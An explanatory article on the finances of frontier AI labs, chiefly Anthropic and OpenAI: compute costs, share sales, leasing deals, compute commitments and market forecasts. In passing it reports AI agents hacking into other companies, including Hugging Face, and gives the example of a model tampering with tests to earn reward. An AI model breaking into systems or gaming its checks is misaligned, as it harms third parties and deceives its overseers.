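# How investment and commercial competition in AI shape the debate about its dangers

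## What AI companies are building and why it takes so much money

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Few companies can afford to be one. In late 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware and spending, counted five companies in the lead by computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The largest labs are planning data centres that cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, in the hope of building AI that can do most of the mental work people now do. Some of the labs' leaders have also warned for years that such AI could do catastrophic harm.

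People disagree about how the money and the warnings affect each other. Some critics think investors and rivals are pushing the labs to be careless with a real danger. Others think the danger is oversold, and that talk of catastrophe helps the labs raise money or win laws that suit them. People in the industry often reply that careful developers need to be among the leaders, and that leading is expensive.

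AI labs build models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A lab sets these numbers by training the model. Software feeds the model vast quantities of text or computer code, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds reward the model for giving answers that people prefer, or for finishing a task such as repairing a faulty program. The lab then sells access to the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns its revenue mainly from subscriptions and usage charges, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026).

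### AGI, catastrophic risk and alignment

OpenAI's stated goal is to bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits everybody. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and OpenAI's own wording has changed. Its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) looked ahead to systems with human performance "on virtually every intellectual task". *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI later publicly defined AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. A machine that could do the work of an accountant and a programmer but could not follow a joke might meet the later definition and not the earlier one. Definitions differ partly because people use them for different purposes. An investor mainly cares about tasks that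 earn a wage, which don't matter especially to a scientist comparing machines with minds. The wording can also have legal consequences, since some of Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI have depended on whether AGI has arrived.

Catastrophic risk, in this debate, is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People might cause this by misusing a model, or an AI system might cause it by acting on its own. When OpenAI (2019) announced its profit-making arm, it warned of both machines pursuing goals that their operator had specified wrongly and malicious people subverting systems already in use. It added a less familiar worry, that the economy might grow out of control without making human lives better. Anthropic used stronger language in its 2026 prospectus, the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before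 it sells shares to the public. It told prospective shareholders that its models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Muppidi and Hirsch counted 94 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. Lawyers want a prospectus to mention anything that might go wrong, so the statement is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers privately expect. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is.

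Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because a lab can reward only what it can measure, and a model may learn to produce that instead of what the lab wants. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests. Some people use the word more broadly to include good conduct in general. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes alignment as the idea that AI should be harmless and act in keeping with human values and intent. Failures so far have been real but far short of catastrophe. According to the same article, the public learned in the summer of 2026 that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs had hacked into other companies.

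### Where the money goes

More computing power has, so far, tended to make better models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this as the one lesson of the past decade of AI. A bigger training run means a model with more adjustable numbers, more material to learn from, or usually both. Either requires more arithmetic, which many thousands of specialised chips do together over weeks or months. The industry calls the chips, their data centres and the electricity that powers them "compute". Better algorithms also matter, as OpenAI said in 2019, but it had found that its most dramatic systems also used the most compute.

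Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. It reached that figure both by pricing the chips by the hour and by adding the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity. Epoch put the electricity at about 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost roughly $25 million to $62 million at the prices it assumed, so most of the expense is the chips. An earlier Epoch study, covering the years from 2016, found that the cost of frontier training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and calculated that the largest would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held. Public estimates have not yet reached that level. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, shows the most expensive run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and still in the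 hundreds of millions. All of these figures are rough, because outsiders have to infer most of them.

These estimates also leave out much of the initial spending on chips. They count only the share of the chips' cost that matches the part of their working life used in a training run, but somebody has to buy the chips first. A typical AI data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

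The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes only a minority of the money spent on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released, and other research. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took about 23% and 12% of research compute.

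If most of the expense lies in finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can avoid much of it, and the leaders are spending more partly because they go first. Followers should then spend a larger share on final runs than leaders do, and Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their figures. MiniMax's share is larger, but Z.ai's is barely so, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Having little compute still handicaps even a good imitator, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two Chinese companies combined.

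Running a chatbot also costs money, because each question a user asks takes more computing, which the industry calls inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its flagship model, against revenue of $6 billion. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of nonpaying users is expensive to run, unlike most earlier software.

The accounts of the two leading independent labs make it possible to compare serving users with building models. OpenAI is not listed, but Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from audited documents that the Financial Times verified. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.07 billion. Its cost of revenue, which is largely inference, was $7.5 billion, as Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, sets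 out; sales and marketing came to $5.73 billion, and research and development to $19.18 billion. Research alone therefore cost more than everything OpenAI earned. (The net loss that Zitron reported, about $38.5 billion, is larger than the operating loss because of a one-off accounting adjustment.)

Anthropic's more recent figures look better. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that $2.38 billion of that went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic had about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left after serving customers, before paying for research, marketing and its sales partners' cut. It made an operating profit of $1.6 billion on an adjusted measure that leaves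 out some costs.

So both companies' current models can bring in more than they cost to run, and the heavy spending is on the next ones. In principle, a lab could stop developing new models and profit from the ones it has. But many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time, and a lab that stopped would presumably lose them to a rival that kept going. So the labs' bills keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute cost $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in the first half of that year.

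Timing increases the need for capital. Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it can know how many customers it will have, so even a lab with fast-growing sales seeks outside funding. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) observes that the largest labs' building plans would cost far more than their current profits, and possibly more than they can raise by themselves.

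### How the labs came to need investors

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, so that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI reasoned that human-level AI might arrive without much warning, and that it would then be important for a leading institution to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Donors pledged $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

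By March 2019 OpenAI had changed its mind about the cost and said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. It created a profit-making arm that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns and the nonprofit in control. The company then had about 100 employees and planned to develop technology rather than commercial products. It worried that a competitive race would make it hard to put safety first, so it repeated a promise to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing.

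Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that July. The deal also won Microsoft a prominent customer, because OpenAI would train its systems on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure (Bass, 2019, *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*). In October Altman told a conference that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Fortune, 2019). Five years later, a speaker in a recording from STVP (2024), an entrepreneurship programme at Stanford University, still explained OpenAI's structure the same way. He said it would be preferable in a sense for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until its mission was complete, but large neural networks "need the compute, end of story".

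OpenAI had planned no commercial products, but ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, quickly became one of the best known in the world. Microsoft, which had first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, made a much larger investment in January 2023. Its total investment had passed $13 billion by October 2025, according to Nolan. Microsoft also receives money from OpenAI, including $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 alone.

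Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because, according to WGCU, they worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Like OpenAI, the company needed capital from the start, and it quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. It released Claude in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and the two companies have competed closely ever since. Anthropic later took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and in November 2026 it sold shares to the public.

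The other three labs have different sources of money. Google DeepMind grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014, and can draw on the profits of one of the world's richest companies. Meta, which owns Facebook, pays for its AI work largely out of advertising revenue. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI as a competitor in 2023. xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

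The founders of OpenAI thought that needing a financial return would interfere with a good outcome, but later decided they could not do the work without investors. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI over safety and made much the same decision. These decisions were not necessarily hypocritical, because if capable AI takes billions of dollars of compute, a lab that refuses the money has little influence over how others build it. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". It remains unclear from the history of these companies whether people who depend on commercial money can keep such a promise, both in what they build and in what they say about its dangers.

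## Where the money comes from and what the companies owe in return

A lab can raise money by selling shares or by borrowing. It can also rent chips that another company buys for it. Anthropic does all three, often with the same few companies. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, so outsiders can now check its accounts in some detail. OpenAI has disclosed much less.

### Selling shares

Investors who buy new shares give the lab cash and become part-owners. The lab pays them no interest and never has to return the money. Anthropic's early buyers were mostly large technology companies and venture capital firms, which take stakes in young companies and hope to sell them later at a profit. In March 2025, investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners put in $3.5 billion and valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5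 billion after latest round*. Fourteen months later, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026), passing OpenAI's valuation for the first time.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026). By the autumn it was seeking more, reportedly at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before counting the new money. According to The Paypers (2026), it told investors that its annualized revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of December.

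The sums raised in the public markets are larger still. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June. On 18 November Anthropic's offering sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, and trading began the next day. About $2 billion of that went to Anthropic's seven founders, who sold some of their own shares, and $79.4 billion went to the company, before bankers' fees. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* names the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips or rent them out, so about a quarter of the money from the two sales came from companies that profit when AI labs buy more computing. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) repeats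 a remark by the investor Howard Marks that all new listings in the United States raise less than $50 billion in a typical year.

News reports that week valued Anthropic at between $1.1 trillion and $2 trillion, partly because they counted different shares. Freedom Bunker multiplies the $83 price by the 13.2 billion shares that existed after the sale, and gets about $1.1 trillion. Employees also hold options to buy 1.77 billion shares cheaply, the company has promised them 1.07 billion more that are not yet theirs, and it has set aside 2.05 billion for future grants. Including all of these gives a "fully diluted" value of $1.5 trillion. The stock opened at $111.50 and ended its first day at $97.17. At the closing price, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion on existing shares and $1.8 trillion fully diluted. The $2 trillion in some headlines is the fully diluted value at the opening price.

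May's $965 billion valuation seems to include options and the like as well, since it implies more than 16 billion shares at the $58.90 investors paid for each. Comparing it with the $1.1 trillion misleadingly suggests that Anthropic gained 14% in six months, when its share price rose 41%. OpenAI's $852 billion is probably also a diluted figure, because private companies usually quote one. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts SpaceX at $1.77 trillion when it listed, but it is unclear which shares that includes.

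A lab doesn't have to repay its shareholders, and legally it owes them rather little else. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who went through Anthropic's filing line by line, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company will pay no dividends and that its founders keep 50.1% of the votes. Shareholders can therefore make money only if the share price rises, and they can express displeasure mainly by selling. Selling still gives them some influence, because a lower share price makes the next sale of shares more costly to the existing owners and reduces the value of the equity promised to employees.

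OpenAI had also planned to go public in 2026. WGCU reports that Altman postponed the listing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the company wanted to deal with safety concerns first. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a more commercial reason, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic, and both reasons may be true.

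### Borrowing, and renting what others have borrowed to buy

Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line from banks, and Amodei told CNBC he hoped the company would one day have a good enough credit rating to borrow more. Other companies also borrow money to buy or build what Anthropic rents.

Epoch AI has traced how this works for one large order of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Investment firms led by Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. It uses the money to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. This is risky for the lenders because Anthropic is only five years old and its technology is changing fast. If it stops paying, they have a claim on the chips, but used chips may not sell for much. So Broadcom, which gains commercially from every TPU system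 that goes into service, has promised to cover most of any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt.

Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the $24 billion covered by this promise from Broadcom, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion lent without it. Epoch AI points out that the second group is also last in line for repayment, so the gap overstates the value of Broadcom's backing. Still, some investors were willing to bet directly on Anthropic in return for a higher rate.

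The buildings are financed in a similar way. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres, which they will lease to a company called Fluidstack, which will supply Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent. In return, at one site, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer.

Under these arrangements Anthropic doesn't have to find $35 billion for chips, but it owes years of fixed rent. Broadcom and Google lose money if Anthropic gets into trouble. The method has spread quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Broadcom announced a further $63 billion deal in October, and that the value of leases Anthropic had signed but not yet begun rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion six months later.

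Epoch AI concluded in August that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the first limit on the labs' growth. Investors have become more pessimistic since then, and technology shares sold off worldwide in the autumn, but the deals have continued. SpaceX arranged to lease $40 billion of chips and other hardware from Apollo. Even Meta, despite its advertising revenue, was trying in October to raise as much as $95 billion by selling shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

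### How Anthropic lost $104 billion without spending it

In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $104 billion. Anews (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of financing agreements, mostly convertible notes, which are loans the lender can swap for shares.

Suppose a backer lends a lab $1 billion through a convertible note, which lets the backer swap the loan for 100 million shares, worth $10 each at the time. If the shares rise to $30, the backer can claim shares worth $3 billion. The note is a debt until the backer converts it, so the lab must record that it owes $3 billion and book the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it has paid nothing. This loss grows as the lab becomes more valuable. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3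 billion in 2025.

The other shareholders do bear a cost, because the backer gets 100 million shares for its $1 billion. A lab that raised the same sum by selling shares at $30 would issue only about 33 million, and the existing owners would keep a larger part of the company. But this cost is unrelated to whether Claude makes money. Business Today attributed the loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year largely to data-centre computing, which can't be right, since Anthropic spent less than $9 billion on computing in those months.

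Anthropic's operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was about $1.3 billion over the nine months, with $693 million lost in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter. The other $8.5 billion or so of the net loss, nearly all from the first half, came from items outside normal operations. Even the operating loss includes costs that Anthropic did not pay in cash. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company recorded a $2 billion charge that quarter for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge and the cost of shares given to staff, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion in the quarter. This measure somewhat overstates profitability, because employees who received no shares would presumably want higher salaries.

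Anthropic still had most of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of both June and September, although it reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the three months in between. Mowshowitz calculates that in the first half of the year it took in $3.9 billion more than it paid out.

Anthropic was roughly breaking even when it listed, but its margins were shrinking. Customers wanted more computing power in the third quarter than Anthropic had reserved, so it bought $5 billion worth at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected the company to be profitable for another quarter or two and then return to losses, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

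### The $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic's larger obligations are future payments. In the last major amendment to its prospectus, on 2 November, the company put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing over several years, often whether or not the buyer needs it.

Earlier reports gave lower numbers. A draft that Reuters saw in September showed $518 billion. Using the version published on 26 October, some newspapers reported $417 billion, which counted only what Anthropic had agreed to since the end of 2025, and Muppidi and Hirsch reported as much as $807 billion. Some of these articles are also wrong about timing. For example, the Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will spend all $518 billion in the coming year,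 but the amended prospectus puts only $69.8 billion of its larger total in the 12 months after September.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks down the $895.4 billion total. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the remainder between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that can be cancelled or that begin only if certain conditions are met. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that fix no dollar amount.

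The five suppliers for which Hindustan Times gives figures all have other ties to Anthropic:

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | shareholder; backs the debt on chips that Anthropic rents |
| Google | about $121 billion | shareholder; sells Claude; makes rival models |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | owns xAI, a rival lab |
| Amazon | about $110 billion | shareholder and lender; sells Claude; makes rival models |
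| Microsoft | $44.9 billion (October filing) | shareholder; sells Claude; makes rival models |

The SpaceX contract is the easiest to leave. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX through 2029, but from 2027 either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Most of the other contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

Whether Anthropic can afford all this depends on growth. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due within a year. If sales held steady, these contracts alone would use up all its revenue. Anthropic also has about $237 billion from the cash it held in September and the proceeds of the November share sales. Even if it put all of that toward the commitments that run to the end of 2030, it would still need about $210 billion from customers or new investors, or somewhat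 less if it cancelled the SpaceX deal.

Amodei said on a podcast early in 2026 that if revenue grew fivefold in a year when the company had planned for tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". Planning for too little growth also costs money. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid extra because it had reserved too little.

OpenAI has planned on a similar scale. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing to around $750 billion through 2030. A projection is less binding than a contract, so the two companies' totals are not strictly comparable. OpenAI also relies heavily on Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a major shareholder. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

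### How money circulates between Amazon and Anthropic

Critics call some of these arrangements circular, because a supplier invests in a lab and the lab uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Amazon's investment in Anthropic is one example.

In November 2024 Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, doubling its total investment to $8 billion. As part of the deal, Anthropic made Amazon's cloud business, AWS, its main provider of computing, and Anthropic has since trained its largest models on Amazon's own chips. In April 2026 the two companies made a similar but larger deal. According to InterCapital (2026), Amazon would invest $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, and Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. By the time of the October filing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion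 more. Some of this is debt, with Anthropic owing Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes at the end of June.

Amazon also earns money by selling Claude to businesses through their AWS accounts. It keeps a fee and passes the rest of the payment to Anthropic, as Google and Microsoft also do. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through these three companies rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% by the first half of 2026. Having the computing power to grow also helps raise Anthropic's valuation, which makes Amazon's stake more valuable.

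One objection to such deals is that they can make an industry look healthier than it is. If a cloud company gives a lab a billion dollars and the lab spends it on cloud services, the cloud company reports a billion dollars of sales, though no outsider has bought anything. This can describe only part of Amazon's deal with Anthropic. Amazon has promised at most $33 billion, and Anthropic has agreed to pay it about $110 billion, so at least $77 billion must come from elsewhere. Anthropic also has nearly 12,000 organisations as customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year, and none of them accounted for more than a tenth of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

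Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI turns out to be less profitable than expected. Share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and companies would not receive revenue they were counting on. Amazon could suffer all three from Anthropic alone, since it owns part of the company, has lent to it, and expects about $110 billion in orders from it. A business that loses money on an investment can ordinarily hope that its other sales hold up, but if Anthropic fell short, Amazon's investment and its sales would both suffer.

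Amazon and Google did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the arrangements, and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it buys so much computing because it needs the capacity for research and customers, and because long contracts are cheaper than buying at the last minute. The shortage in the third quarter supports this explanation, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks the demand is fictitious. But it doesn't really address the IMF's concern, which would apply even if all of today's demand were real. Anthropic also warned investors that relying on these companies "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest".

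### Why the newest model matters so much

Anthropic has to keep increasing its sales to pay for its commitments. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. In *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026), Azeem Azhar, who writes about technology and business, takes this as a sign that new models are key to growth.

The figure probably exaggerates how much Anthropic would lose by waiting. A lab that releases a new model every couple of months will almost automatically earn most of its money from recent models, because customers switch to the latest version. Many of them would have kept paying for the old one if there had been nothing newer. Knowing how many would have left would require evidence of what happens when a lab falls behind.

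In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, after growing by 144% in the quarter before. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that business is slower in summer. Growth of 47% in three months is still fast, but the slowdown suggests that customers notice quickly when a rival has something better.

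Falling prices add to the pressure. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Lower prices on new models and discounts for particular customers reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Epoch AI estimates, according to Yeni Şafak, that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot sells access to one downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what developers spent there. Many customers will evidently pay more for a better model, but they may not do so for long once cheaper models catch up.

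A lab in this position has a strong reason to release models often. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow development of the most advanced AI, and in the same month Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which The Korea Times describes as a move to counter OpenAI's momentum. The timing looks awkward, but he was asking competitors to slow down too. Anthropic has told investors that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits, according to Yeni Şafak. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

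Amodei argued on the day of the listing that the new money would make it easier to do the right thing. He has a point for now, because $237 billion would cover more than three years of compute payments at the coming year's rate, even without revenue from customers. But the payments are due to rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, unless Anthropic gets out of some of the contracts. A delay that it could easily afford in 2026 may be much harder to afford then.

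## The trillion-dollar markets that investors expect

At its listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so its new shareholders were paying mainly for future sales. Companies and their bankers justify such prices with figures in the trillions of dollars, which are easy to confuse because they measure different things. A total addressable market, or TAM, is the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every possible customer for its kind of product. A revenue forecast is an estimate of what one company will sell. A forecast gain in GDP covers the whole economy, including benefits that earn AI companies nothing. Anthropic has pointed investors to a market of about $40 trillion a year, while the revenue forecast behind its valuation was about $200 billion for 2028.

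### What the $40 trillion includes

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would tell investors its total addressable market (TAM) was more than $30 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, compared this with US GDP, which is about the same size. The prospectus came out two months later and gave no TAM. Anthropic wrote instead that the work of "knowledge workers", which usually means people such as lawyers and programmers, was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025. It described its near-term opportunity as making that work more productive. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* treats the $40 trillion figure as effectively a TAM.

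Most companies define their market more narrowly than Anthropic does. Snowflake, which sells data storage, multiplied its number of potential customers by what each might spend. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by valuing every mile that people travel by car or public transport. Anthropic's figure covers the whole output of people whose work a model might do or speed up. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist whom Nolan interviewed, thinks a case can be made for this, because if Claude writes a program from start to finish, it competes for money spent on programmers' wages rather than on other software.

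AI companies could collect the full $40 trillion only by doing all the work and charging as much as people did, which would give customers little reason to switch. Suppose a company pays someone $500 to translate a contract, and a model can do it equally well with $2 of computing. The $40 trillion includes the $500. A lab with no competitors might charge $400 for the job, but if several labs have such a model, the price will fall towards $2 and the customer will keep most of the difference.

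SpaceX made a similar claim when it listed in June. It put its market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI, according to The Daily Upside's *The SpaceX IPO Is About Way More Than Just Rocket Ships*. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on the sale, forecast that SpaceX's AI revenue would reach $322 billion by 2030, about 100 times its 2025 level but only about 1% of the claimed market. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calls TAM a "gaming tool" for founders and bankers in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026). Brunicki expects professional investors to ignore the headline number and model a company's cash flow themselves, but thinks small investors are more likely to take the number literally.

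### Forecasts for the whole economy

McKinsey, a consultancy, estimated in 2023 that AI could add between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. MIT Sloan presents this figure alongside more cautious ones. McKinsey added up the value of many uses of AI and of the time that workers might save. Its estimate is of potential, which companies would realise only by using AI almost everywhere. Anthropic cites a forecast of $22.5 trillion by 2031 from the research firm IDC, which is a cumulative total for several years, whereas McKinsey's figure is annual. World GDP was $118 trillion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so if IDC's total covers six years, it averages about 3% of GDP a year.

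Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, expects much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, he assumed that AI could affect tasks making up 20% of GDP, that employers would find 23% of these worth automating within ten years, that they would save 27% of the labour cost, and that labour accounted for 53.5% of the value produced. Multiplying the four gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by somewhat more, 1% to 1.5%.

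Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with inputs of 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and got 6.8%, about ten times as much. In a 2026 paper that Anthropic hosts, Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula and got between 0.7% and 13.4% by 2030, depending on the scenario. Nearly all the disagreement is about the inputs, so using the formula does little to resolve it.

Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that Acemoglu repeated his forecast in October 2026, while calling it "no more than a guesstimate". He also conceded, according to Inc. Russia, that models had improved faster than he expected, which makes his 20% figure look low now. His case for slow adoption is stronger, because electricity also spread slowly. Central power stations opened in New York and London in 1881, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s.

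*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, predicts fairly modest growth even though both believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year. Moll and Imas think anything above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. (Even 4.7% would double incomes in 15 years.) One of their reasons is that explosive growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. If legal drafting becomes nearly free, people may spend less on it in total, and more on things like housing and care that AI can't easily supply. Lower spending on automated work would also be a problem for companies that sell AI.

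Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement reports that even when respondents assumed rapid progress in AI, only the industry insiders expected growth of more than 4% a year. Klement suspects this was partly "talking your own book", an investors' phrase for promoting what you already own.

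### What a $1.5 trillion price requires

The revenue Anthropic needs to satisfy its investors can be estimated without a figure for its total addressable market (TAM). If they want a return of 10% a year, the company's value must grow from $1.5 trillion to about $3.9 trillion in ten years, because it pays no dividends. If investors then pay 20 times its yearly profit, it must earn about $195 billion a year. At a profit margin of 25%, that requires selling about $780 billion worth of AI a year.

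Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, would have to grow more than elevenfold, or about 28% a year for ten years. If the company issued new shares, revenue would have to grow even more, because each existing share would be a smaller part of the company.

Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Revenue needed in ten years |
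|---|---|
| As above | $780 billion |
| Investors accept 8% a year | $650 billion |
| Investors want 12% a year | $930 billion |
| Shares sell for 30 times profit | $520 billion |
| Shares sell for 15 times profit | $1,040 billion |
| Profit is 40% of revenue | $490 billion |
| Profit is 10% of revenue | $1,950 billion |

The profit margin matters most, because nobody knows whether selling AI will be more like selling software, where margins are often high, or like running an airline, where they are often low.

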